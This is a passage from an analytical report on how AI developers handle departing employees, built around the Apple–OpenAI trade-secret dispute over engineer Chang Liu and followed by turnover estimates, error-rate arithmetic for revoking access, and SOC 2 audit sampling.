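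Redaction works less well for a scientific paper than for an audit. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions even though Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Readers may accept an auditor's judgment without all the evidence, but other scientists need the method and data to repeat an experiment, and a conference is unlikely to accept a paper that omits them.

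Developers can avoid many of these disputes by planning joint projects around public models and data, and by clearing results every few months instead of at the end. In the example above, the students would then lose only the tests on the unreleased model when their co-author left.

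## Chang Liu's exit from Apple to OpenAI, step by step

Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who had worked on the iPhone, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026. In July Apple sued Liu, OpenAI, OpenAI's chief hardware officer Tang Tan, and io Products, a hardware startup that OpenAI had bought. The dispute concerns hardware secrets, not AI models, and Liu was joining an AI developer rather than leaving one. No court has decided whether anyone took a trade secret. The case is still relevant because both sides have described the exit in unusual detail, and it involved almost every step of an ordinary offboarding procedure.

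### What Apple alleges

Chang Liu resigned and left Apple on Thursday, January 22, saying he would start at OpenAI the following Tuesday, according to Apple's August motion for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continues). Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the motion. By that account, he was open about where he was going, unlike Di Liu, whom Apple accuses in a separate case of hiding a move to Snap. But Apple had hours, instead of its standard two weeks, to complete the exit.

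The rest of Apple's account comes mainly from its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026). Apple contacted Liu to schedule an exit interview, get his signature on a confidentiality reminder and confirm that he had returned his devices. He didn't respond, and he kept at least one company laptop. Within hours of leaving, he told Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, who still worked at Apple, "I still have another computer."

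Around February 9, Liu found that he could still get into Apple's network storage, which holds confidential engineering files on a cloud service run by another company. Apple says it ends this access when people leave and blames a rare authentication flaw that it hadn't known about. Liu wrote to Peng that his access was "so funny". Over the following weeks he downloaded dozens of files, including a compilation of more than 1,000 pages and a presentation on making and testing circuit boards. Daring Fireball gives the total as 37 documents on five occasions, the last on April 27. If that is right, this one system was exposed for at least 95 days.

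Liu also allegedly used Peng's work laptop, which could still connect to Apple's network because she was an employee. Closing his own accounts could not have prevented that. According to Apple, Peng kept him updated on current projects, and he coached her on copying files without alerting the security team. He also allegedly asked her to move their conversation to LINE, a private messaging app. Peng left for OpenAI on April 16.

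Apple found many of the messages on a former colleague's work laptop, apparently Peng's. Apple sued 85 days after Peng left. If it had wiped the laptop for a new employee in the meantime without first making a forensic image, it would have lost some of its best evidence.

### The handover that went on after he left

OpenAI replied on August 3 with a blog post, OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which includes messages between Liu and his former colleagues. OpenAI chose which messages to publish and removed names and technical details. Converted to California time, they give this sequence:

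| Date and time | What the messages show |
|---|---|
| January 22, 8:43 a.m. | Liu tells a colleague, apparently his manager, that they need to talk |
| January 22, 3:25 p.m. | They start copying his files to a 64-gigabyte drive, although there seem to be about 200 gigabytes |
| January 23, 9:13 a.m. | The manager restarts a failed transfer and plans to click "the sad button" in Workday, a personnel system, once it finishes |
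| January 23, 11:33 a.m. | An odd message makes the manager nervous, and he decides to click the button before the transfer is complete |
| January 26, 5:45 p.m. | Liu lets the manager stay signed in to his iCloud account, but suggests signing out of iMessage because OpenAI material might appear |
| January 30, 5:34 p.m. | The manager signs out of the account and declines to keep a copy of its contents |
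| February 13, 5:39 p.m. | The manager asks Liu to explain an earlier piece of work |
| March 5, 1:23 p.m. | The manager asks about a power design and whom to contact |

The Workday button probably records a departure. If it also prompts IT to close accounts, Liu kept his normal access into the day after his last day because his manager hadn't finished copying files. The manager had a good reason to wait, since he was trying to save the team's work. But IT could have moved the files to a company folder itself while closing Liu's login.

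The messages also show how messy it is to recover company files from a personal account. The manager had a laptop that was still signed in to Liu's iCloud. For four days after Liu suggested signing out of iMessage, the laptop may have been able to receive messages from OpenAI, which could have accidentally given an Apple manager a competitor's secrets.

Apple's own practices helped put the files there. 9to5Mac's *Apple lawsuit against OpenAI says iCloud mess didn’t play a role* cites a report by the news outlet The Information that Apple encourages new staff to use their existing personal Apple accounts with the iCloud storage it pays for. Colleagues then share work documents with those accounts. Apple removes departing employees from the folders it manages, but they may keep documents that someone shared with them personally and receive later updates to them. A former employee could therefore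 hold new Apple information without doing anything to get it.

Informal questions after Liu's last day led to another leak. On February 13, while Liu was working for OpenAI, the manager appears to have sent him an Apple schematic, which OpenAI blacked out in the published version. On March 5, Liu told his former colleagues which team folder to look in and which people to ask. Someone on the thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed, and the manager moved the discussion inside the company.

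Teams normally have a few questions for someone who left in a hurry. A company can allow these questions for a couple of weeks through one named person, who asks only for what the leaver remembers and never sends files or asks her to look anything up. The manager's first question, on January 26, would probably have fitted that rule, but the schematic would not have.

### Do the requests for help explain the downloads?

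OpenAI says that Liu opened Apple files to help former colleagues with Apple's work and that the documents had nothing to do with his job at OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Apple-OpenAI Fight Escalates With New MacBook Evidence* (2026).

Apple responds that the messages explain conduct it never complained about. It accepts that Liu helped return files from iCloud, but says in its motion that the disputed downloads came from the separate network storage. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss lawsuit*, Apple also told the court that a manager's question about the handover did not authorise Liu to search the company's files.

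The published messages give limited support to OpenAI's explanation. No one in them asks Liu to open a file, and on March 5 he told the others where to find one. By Apple's account, he discovered he had access four days before the February 13 question and was still downloading files 53 days after the March 5 question. OpenAI may have other messages, and Apple's list of files is partly secret. Comparing the five download dates with every request for help would be a good test of the explanation.

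Evidence from Liu's old laptop may settle more of the dispute. MacRumors' *Apple Says Former Engineer Used Stolen Trade Secrets at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Apple got the laptop back only after suing. Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026) reports Apple's allegation that Liu had been using it since he left. On August 31, Apple told the court what an initial examination had found. According to Daring Fireball's *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu’s MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), Apple alleges that Liu used a confidential circuit schematic in his work at OpenAI, that others there knew about his access, and that he sent a colleague instructions for destroying evidence after he learned of Apple's investigation. TechRepublic identifies the colleague as Peng.

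If Liu did use the schematic at OpenAI, the claim that the files were irrelevant to his job there would be hard to defend. But most of the new material is sealed or blacked out, so outsiders have only Apple's description of it.

### Where the accounts agree

| Control | Apple's account | OpenAI's account | Agreed or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Liu resigned and left on January 22 | Apple gives leavers too little time to hand over | The date is agreed, the blame disputed |
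| Exit interview and reminder | Apple asked, and Liu didn't respond | The August post doesn't address this | Apple's claim stands unanswered in the post |
| Equipment | Liu kept a laptop and went on using it | Apple gives leavers too little time to return devices | The late return is agreed, the reason disputed |
| Network storage | A rare flaw left his access open | Apple commonly fails to end leavers' access | The residual access is agreed, how common it is disputed |
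| Downloads | Liu took files and used at least one at OpenAI | He was helping former colleagues | Disputed |
| Personal iCloud | Liu helped to return files | Apple encourages staff to use personal accounts | The copying is agreed |
| Questions after the last day | They gave him no permission to open files | They explain why he did | The questions are agreed, their meaning disputed |

OpenAI set out its complaints about notice, devices, iCloud and former colleagues in an August 31 filing, which 9to5Mac's *OpenAI calls trade secret dispute ‘a mess of Apple’s own making’* summarises. The complaint about notice is weak in this case, because by Apple's account Liu chose to resign and leave on the same day. The one about iCloud is stronger, and the messages support it.

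OpenAI calls residual access a common problem at Apple, but its post gives no figures or other examples. Apple says that the storage flaw affected only a few other users and that it found no sign in its logs that they took anything. Either way, access continued despite Apple's policy of ending it. An IT department can find this kind of fault by testing a leaver's login on each important system after closing the account, and by comparing its download logs with the list of people who have left.

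Apple evidently had the logs, because a forensic specialist used them to document the downloads for the court. An automatic alert for any download by a former employee could have drawn attention to Liu in February. It would not require assessing whether the files were sensitive or the person was honest, since nobody should be downloading company files after leaving.

A remote lock could have stopped Liu from using the laptop. Apple knew on January 22 that he was joining a company that planned to compete in hardware, and that he had not confirmed returning his devices. If he did keep using the laptop for months, no lock took effect. His colleagues at Apple had one of his laptops in the office, which may have made it easier to overlook a second one.

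### Apple's letter to OpenAI

Before Apple sued, its outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, wrote to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, on February 23 about former Apple staff who had kept confidential information. Minutes later Gross accidentally sent Chang a second email, meant for a former employee named Wang, thanking him for a phone call. Chang, who had never spoken to Gross, complained to Apple. Gross apologised the next day.

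Apple says OpenAI never answered the letter. OpenAI says Apple did not raise the specific allegations in the lawsuit and had said it was "resolving any issues". In the email that OpenAI published, that phrase refers to Wang, who had called promptly and offered to help Apple resolve them. It does not clearly mean that OpenAI could ignore the letter.

The mistake was serious if Apple's dates are right, because Liu's last download came nine weeks after the letter. A former employer that wants help should name the person, device and account, and say what it wants the new employer to do. The new employer should acknowledge the letter and tell the people concerned to keep their records and stop using anything they still have from the former employer. It can do this without admitting that anyone stole anything.

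### The leaked offboarding checklist

Tan spent 24 years at Apple, where he became a vice president of product design. Apple alleges that he kept or obtained an internal managers' document marked "Need to Know" that describes its offboarding procedures, including forensic and security checks. OpenAI staff called it "a checklist that Tang put together" and shared it with recruits before they gave notice.

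According to Apple, OpenAI also advised recruits on how to leave. It told them not to name their next employer and explained how to avoid the "dreaded walk out", so that they could stay for the usual two weeks. It said they would not sign anything at the exit interview and told them to let OpenAI know "asap" if Apple asked them to sign something. Apple says that people leaving for OpenAI have since skipped their notice period and ignored messages from Apple's security staff.

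OpenAI has acknowledged that Tan kept the document. It says he wanted new hires to comply with Apple's procedures, and 9to5Mac reports that it repeated this explanation in a later brief. A checklist could help an honest person return everything. The advice about hiding the next employer, if OpenAI gave it, is harder to explain that way, because a recruit can return a laptop without concealing where she is going. The advice about signing is more ambiguous, since a cautious lawyer might give the same advice.

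Competitors will eventually get copies of an exit procedure, because every manager who leaves has read it. Server logs and restrictions based on what a person can access still work when that person knows about them. A laptop inspection is much less useful against someone who expects it, because they can photograph the screen or use another device.

An AI developer that hires from competitors can tell recruits in a short note to return everything, bring no files or parts, take part in the exit interview, and send any document they are unsure about to an independent lawyer. If the developer used a public note or wrote its own, it also wouldn't have to explain why it was circulating a rival's confidential one.

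### OpenAI's allegation about its own leaver

On October 14, OpenAI told the same court that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and said it might file its own claims.

This part of the dispute is closest to the usual worry about AI developers, since the files concerned an AI product and the person was leaving the developer. It also has the least public evidence. OpenAI raised it while defending itself against a very similar claim, so it had a strong motive to look for a case like this. The allegation may still be true, since a company that searches its logs because of a lawsuit may well find copying it would otherwise have missed.

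If the allegation is true, OpenAI's own controls failed to stop an employee from taking confidential files. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) reports that OpenAI had blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures" for Liu's access. Apple could now make a similar criticism of OpenAI.

The right remedy would depend on when the employee copied the files. If it was before leaving, ending access on the last day would have been too late, and reviewing recent transfers before the exit would have been more likely to help. In Liu's case, by contrast, better access revocation could have stopped the downloads.

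### The October agreement

The two companies had argued since July about who should search for Apple's material. Apple wanted OpenAI to produce witnesses and, according to OpenAI's lawyers, to have hundreds of employees fill in questionnaires. The lawyers replied on July 20 that "Apple confidential information" was too general a term for a forensic search, and that Apple first had to say which trade secrets it meant. In August Apple widened its claims, saying that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). Those 11 are about 3% of the more than 400 former Apple staff who Apple says now work at OpenAI, though they include only the people Apple has found.

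In September OpenAI asked the court to strike two expert declarations that Apple had filed, as Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses Apple of improperly adding new evidence to lawsuit*. The companies then settled the immediate question themselves. On October 15 they signed an agreement, which Judge Edward Davila approved the next day. According to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the defendants agreed:

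- not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information
- not to destroy relevant evidence
- to submit forensic images of their employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information, for Apple's expert to inspect within 14 days.

The agreement ended Apple's request for a preliminary injunction without any finding against OpenAI. As of October 23, no court had ruled on whether Liu, Tan or OpenAI took trade secrets, or on whether Apple's weak exit controls would defeat its claim.

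Nine months after Liu left, Apple obtained through a lawsuit the kind of check it had tried to begin on his last day. But Apple's expert can examine only the devices and accounts that someone has identified as holding Apple information, and an employee may forget an old account or choose not to mention it. xAI alleges that it had the same problem with Xuechen Li.

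## Whether exit controls hold up under fast growth and high turnover

Apple had a written exit procedure and a security team, but it says Chang Liu could still get into its network storage weeks after he left for OpenAI. Many AI developers have less practice at handling departures. A company that wrote its procedure for a few hundred staff may now employ several thousand, and it has probably added systems faster than it has listed them, so it has more exits to process and each one takes more work.

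### How many people leave

None of the large developers seems to publish its annual turnover, so outsiders have to estimate it from headcounts, public profiles and news reports.

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to registration filing figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If a tenth of Anthropic's staff left each year, its exits would have risen from about two a week to about ten.

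The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). His estimate isn't a company figure, but it is consistent with the headcounts. At a steady rate of growth, a company that goes from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months doubles about every eight and a half months, so about half its staff joined within that time. Recent hires have had less time to collect permissions, which makes their exits simpler, but many of their managers may never have handled a departure there.

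The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which published them in 2025. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes them as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. Fortune described the same percentages as covering people hired over the last two years. Those people would have been there for only about a year on average, so the same percentages would imply roughly twice the annual losses. The table below uses TechRepublic's description because it is more specific.

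Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer data on hires per departure from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives and non-technical staff, and may have missed some people in the jobs it covered.

| Developer | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure |
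|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The third column assumes that people leave at the same rate in both years. A company can have a high ratio in the last column because few people leave or because it hires many, so the ratio is not a turnover rate.

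The ratio of hires to departures, combined with a growth rate, gives a rough estimate of turnover. Zeki found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year. If OpenAI starts a year with 100 such people, it ends with 197. At 5.7 hires per departure, each departure comes with a net gain of 4.7 people, so a gain of 97 implies about 21 departures, or 14% of the average headcount. For Anthropic, which grew by 152% a year, the same calculation gives 4%. Neither result is precise, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover only 2025.

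Both estimates are below SignalFire's, perhaps because so many staff are new and few people leave in their first months. If so, exits will rise when hiring slows. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, and some may resign once they have the money.

If OpenAI's ratio held for all its staff, growing from 4,500 people to 8,000 would involve about 745 departures. A developer with 5,000 staff and 20% annual turnover would have 1,000 departures a year, which is towards the high end of these estimates.

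### Many exits at once

xAI has no comparable retention figure, but its exits have come in bursts. It lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks in early 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. Gizmodo later reported that all 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders had gone. By May more than 50 staff had left through layoffs, firings and resignations, most of them people who worked on the Grok models, as Ashraf (2026), in *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta*, wrote, citing The Information.

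SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI in February, and most of xAI's co-founders left between then and late March, according to an investor group's letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group complained that SpaceX had left these departures out of its June registration filing.

For a while after a merger, the combined company may have two personnel databases and two identity providers. HR can record a departure in one company's database while the person's account with the other company's identity provider stays open. Nothing public shows that this happened at xAI. A company can reduce the risk by choosing one personnel database as the authority on who works there before it starts merging accounts.

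The staff who handle offboarding may leave in the same wave as everyone else. In its October 2025 answer to xAI's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that xAI had lost its general counsel and another senior lawyer within a few months. OpenAI was defending itself against a claim that it had poached xAI's staff, so it had a motive to portray departures from xAI as widespread.

At Google DeepMind, colleagues have left together. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other researchers from his AlphaFold project soon followed. In August, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a startup. Nolan reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left.

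Group departures undermine the handover. If a departing researcher passes her service accounts to a teammate who resigns two weeks later, the company has to find those accounts again with nobody to ask, so a manager can name a second successor from another team. Security should also look at the people who stay, because a colleague who plans to follow can keep passing on files before leaving, as Apple alleges Alyssa Peng did for Liu.

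Of the people who left DeepMind's research and engineering jobs in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If DeepMind made everyone joining a competitor leave immediately, it would lose the handover from at least 60% of the people leaving these jobs. It would lose fewer handovers if it based its rules on what each person can access.

DeepMind has also moved many people internally. The Financial Times reported in July that it had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors over the previous year, many to its Gemini models. Unless somebody removed their old permissions when they moved, IT will have to close their access from both jobs when they leave.

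Some departing staff later return. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the startup she co-founded, and was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A company that rehires someone should base their access on the new job description. Reactivating the old account may restore permissions that nobody has reviewed for years.

Weng was the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year. Fortune (2026) notes that young labs struggle to match the cash pay at larger rivals. Young labs can also have very few people who know where every key is, so a lab may lose most of that knowledge when one person resigns.

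Layoffs leave IT the least time to revoke access. Suppose a developer dismisses 100 people in one morning and each has 40 separate permissions. If each takes two minutes to revoke, IT needs 133 hours to revoke all 4,000, or more than 13 hours for a team of ten. If the team starts with the company accounts, it can close those in 20 minutes, then move on to any permissions that give access to model weights or training code.

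### How a 1% error rate adds up

In ordinary months, the risk comes from small errors repeated many times. If a developer has 1,000 exits a year and each leaver has 40 access grants that IT must end separately, that makes 40,000 grants a year. If IT misses 1% of them, 400 stay open.

If 1,000 people leave a developer each year, each with 40 accounts, and IT has an independent 99% chance of closing each account, the chance of closing all of one person's accounts is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About 330 people a year would therefore leave with at least one account still open.

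| Share of grants missed | Grants left open | Clean exits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 96% |
| 1% | 400 | 67% |
| 4% | 1,600 | 20% |

These percentages assume that missing one grant makes IT no more or less likely to miss another, but real errors tend to cluster. If HR never tells IT about ten of the exits, all 400 missed grants could belong to those ten people, and 99% of exits would be clean. If one system fails to close accounts for 400 different leavers, only 60% of exits would be clean.

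When HR fails to report an exit, the company has to fix the notification process. More reminders to managers won't help if one system keeps failing to remove access, because IT has to fix that system. A developer that records only the total number of access grants it failed to revoke can't tell which problem it has.

### What central login changes

Suppose the developer puts 30 of the 40 access grants behind single sign-on. Closing the company account then ends all 30, so IT has 11 steps per departure instead of 40. With the same 1% error rate per step, about 90% of departures have no errors.

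The expected number of open grants is still 400, however. IT misses the company account in ten of the 1,000 exits, which leaves 300 grants open, and it also misses 100 of the separate grants. The ten people whose accounts stay open keep most of their access, which may be worse than 400 open grants spread across everyone who left.

The main benefit of a single account is that it is easy to check. IT can compare the identity provider's list with HR's every night. If that cuts the error rate for company accounts to 0.1%, the expected number of open grants falls from 400 to 130.

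Single sign-on also tends to cover the easy systems first, often leaving out the static keys, shared secrets and personal GitHub accounts that IT finds hardest to track. If IT misses 3% of those instead of 1%, the share of clean exits drops to about 74%, even with the nightly check. A developer that reports having 95% of its applications behind single sign-on may still have most of its risk in the other 5%.

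### Measured failure rates

The best counts come from government auditors, who can demand both personnel and system records. The audit of the IRS, the US tax agency, found a 4% rate of unreturned equipment, which fell to just under 2% after the agency searched again. That rate covers laptops and phones, which people can see and count, so forgotten digital keys may well be more common.

Audits of access itself have found the same kind of failure, though they don't give a single rate that another employer could use. An earlier IRS audit found that some former contractor staff still had access to buildings and systems. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported in 2022 that the department's immigration service had not consistently removed access when people left their posts, and reported a similar problem at its emergency management agency in 2023. Both agencies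 were subject to NIST's controls at the time.

Academic evidence is more indirect. The study of exposed keys by Demir and colleagues covers website owners, not departing staff, but it shows that people who know about a live key often do nothing about it.

Surveys give higher numbers but deserve less weight. In 2017 OneLogin, which sells single sign-on software, surveyed about 500 people who made IT decisions at US companies. Nearly half knew of former employees who could still get into company applications, and 20% said failing to remove such access had contributed to a data breach. The first figure isn't the share of leavers who keep access, because a respondent at a company with 10,000 leavers could answer yes after learning of only one.

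None of these sources covers an AI developer. Private companies have no inspector general and little reason to publish counts of their own mistakes. AI developers could make more or fewer of these mistakes than a tax agency. They employ capable engineers and have mostly modern systems, but they grow much faster and create far more keys. The 1% in the calculation above is an assumption, and a developer should replace it with its own figure.

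### Measuring a company's own exits

To check whether leavers still have access, a developer can compare HR's records with the accounts on each system. It is better to start with every account and find a current worker for each one than to start with last year's leavers and look for their accounts. This also catches contractors and guests who never appeared in HR's database. Personal GitHub usernames need a separate list, because they may look nothing like the person's name.

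The company should measure how long it takes to revoke access, starting when the person's work ends. Starting when HR updates the database leaves out the delay before that update, which is often the delay that matters most. The company should also look beyond the typical case. If IT closes 950 of 1,000 accounts within an hour and the other 50 after 30 days, the median is under an hour even though 50 people had access for a month.

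IT can test whether old credentials still work by creating an invented employee with a researcher's usual access, putting it through the exit procedure and then trying every login, key and open session. This finds faults that affect everyone but is poor at finding rare ones. If a flaw affects 1% of accounts, ten test employees have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. According to PPC Land (2026), Apple describes the flaw in Liu's case as rare, and found and fixed it only through its investigation of him.

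Searching the logs for activity by people who have left can catch a rare flaw in the exit controls, but only if someone has used that flaw to get in. The search won't find access that is still open but unused. It also can't cover systems that keep no logs, so the report should list those systems.

A company can estimate how many open credentials its exit checks miss by having two reviewers separately examine the same exits. Suppose that, across 200 exits, the first reviewer finds 30 open credentials and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If she found 40% of all open credentials, there are about 50 in total. Together the reviewers found 38, so they missed about 12. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss a credential that nobody recorded.

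### What a SOC 2 audit samples

Many technology companies show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to 12 months.

A SOC 2 auditor usually tests a sample. For departures, the auditor might choose 25 leavers from HR's list and check that IT closed their accounts by the company's own deadline. Like NIST's controls, SOC 2 sets no specific time limit, so a company with a one-week deadline can pass.

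An auditor who finds no failures in a random sample of 25 exits can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is no higher than about 11%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in the sample is (1 − *p*)²⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 11.3%. At a developer with 1,000 exits a year, that rate would mean 113 failures. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would have to examine about 300 exits and find no failures.

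An audit's chance of finding errors also depends on how many of each person's grants the auditor checks. Suppose IT misses 1% of grants at random. An auditor who checks only the company account for each of the 25 leavers has a 78% chance of finding no errors. Few audits check all 40 grants for each leaver, but one that did would almost certainly find errors, since the chance of finding none is less than one in 20,000.

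If HR was never told that a contractor left, the contractor won't be on its list of departures and can't be in the audit sample. The audit may also cover only the service that customers buy, such as access to a model over the internet, and leave out the research cluster. A customer who wants to know about exits should read the audit report's description of what it covers, then ask how the auditor drew the sample.

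An internal team has the advantage that it can run a script every night to compare all 1,000 exits with the main systems. This takes little more work than checking 25 and eliminates sampling error. The outside auditor can then spend the time checking whether the script works and what it can't detect.

### What developers disclose

AI developers publish much about how they protect model weights but very little about how they handle departing staff. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its network. Both would help against an employee who tries to copy a model before resigning, but neither ends that person's access when they leave. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels. The 2026 version of those levels includes structured offboarding, but referring to them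 doesn't show how well the company carries it out.

None of the published safety frameworks seems to give a deadline for closing departing staff's accounts or the share of departures that meet it. The law doesn't require either. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders as well as outsiders, but leaves the details to them. SOC 2 reports may contain more, but companies usually share them only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

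Lawsuits have produced some of the most specific statements. OpenAI told the court in the xAI case that it requires everyone it hires to agree not to bring in confidential information from previous employers or use it at OpenAI. This control on arriving staff depends on their honesty, just as a termination certificate depends on the honesty of departing staff.

xAI listed its own protections when it sued Xuechen Li. It said it trains all staff in security and tests those who handle sensitive data. It checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who may see company data, encrypts and updates their devices, and has a dedicated security team and a written policy. It had also adopted Revision 3 of NIST's SP 800-171 as a baseline and achieved "SOC 2, Type II compliance".

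xAI makes these claims in a case where it has to persuade a court that it took reasonable measures, and nearly all of them concern current employees. Its list, which it presents as incomplete, includes no deadline for closing a leaver's accounts and no check of their recent downloads. Adopting a standard as a baseline is also weaker than having an outsider confirm that the company meets it. xAI did have an outside audit for SOC 2, but the complaint doesn't give the audit period, the systems covered or the number of exits the auditor tested.

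Li's exit could have passed an audit of account closures even if all of xAI's claims about it are true. IT could have closed his accounts on time on August 1, a week after he allegedly copied the files.

A developer could publish more useful figures without helping an attacker. It could give the number of exits in the year, including contractors, and the share in which it revoked every known credential within 24 hours. It could also report the longest delay and how often a later check found something that IT had missed. If it reported that these checks found nothing, it would need to explain how thorough they were.
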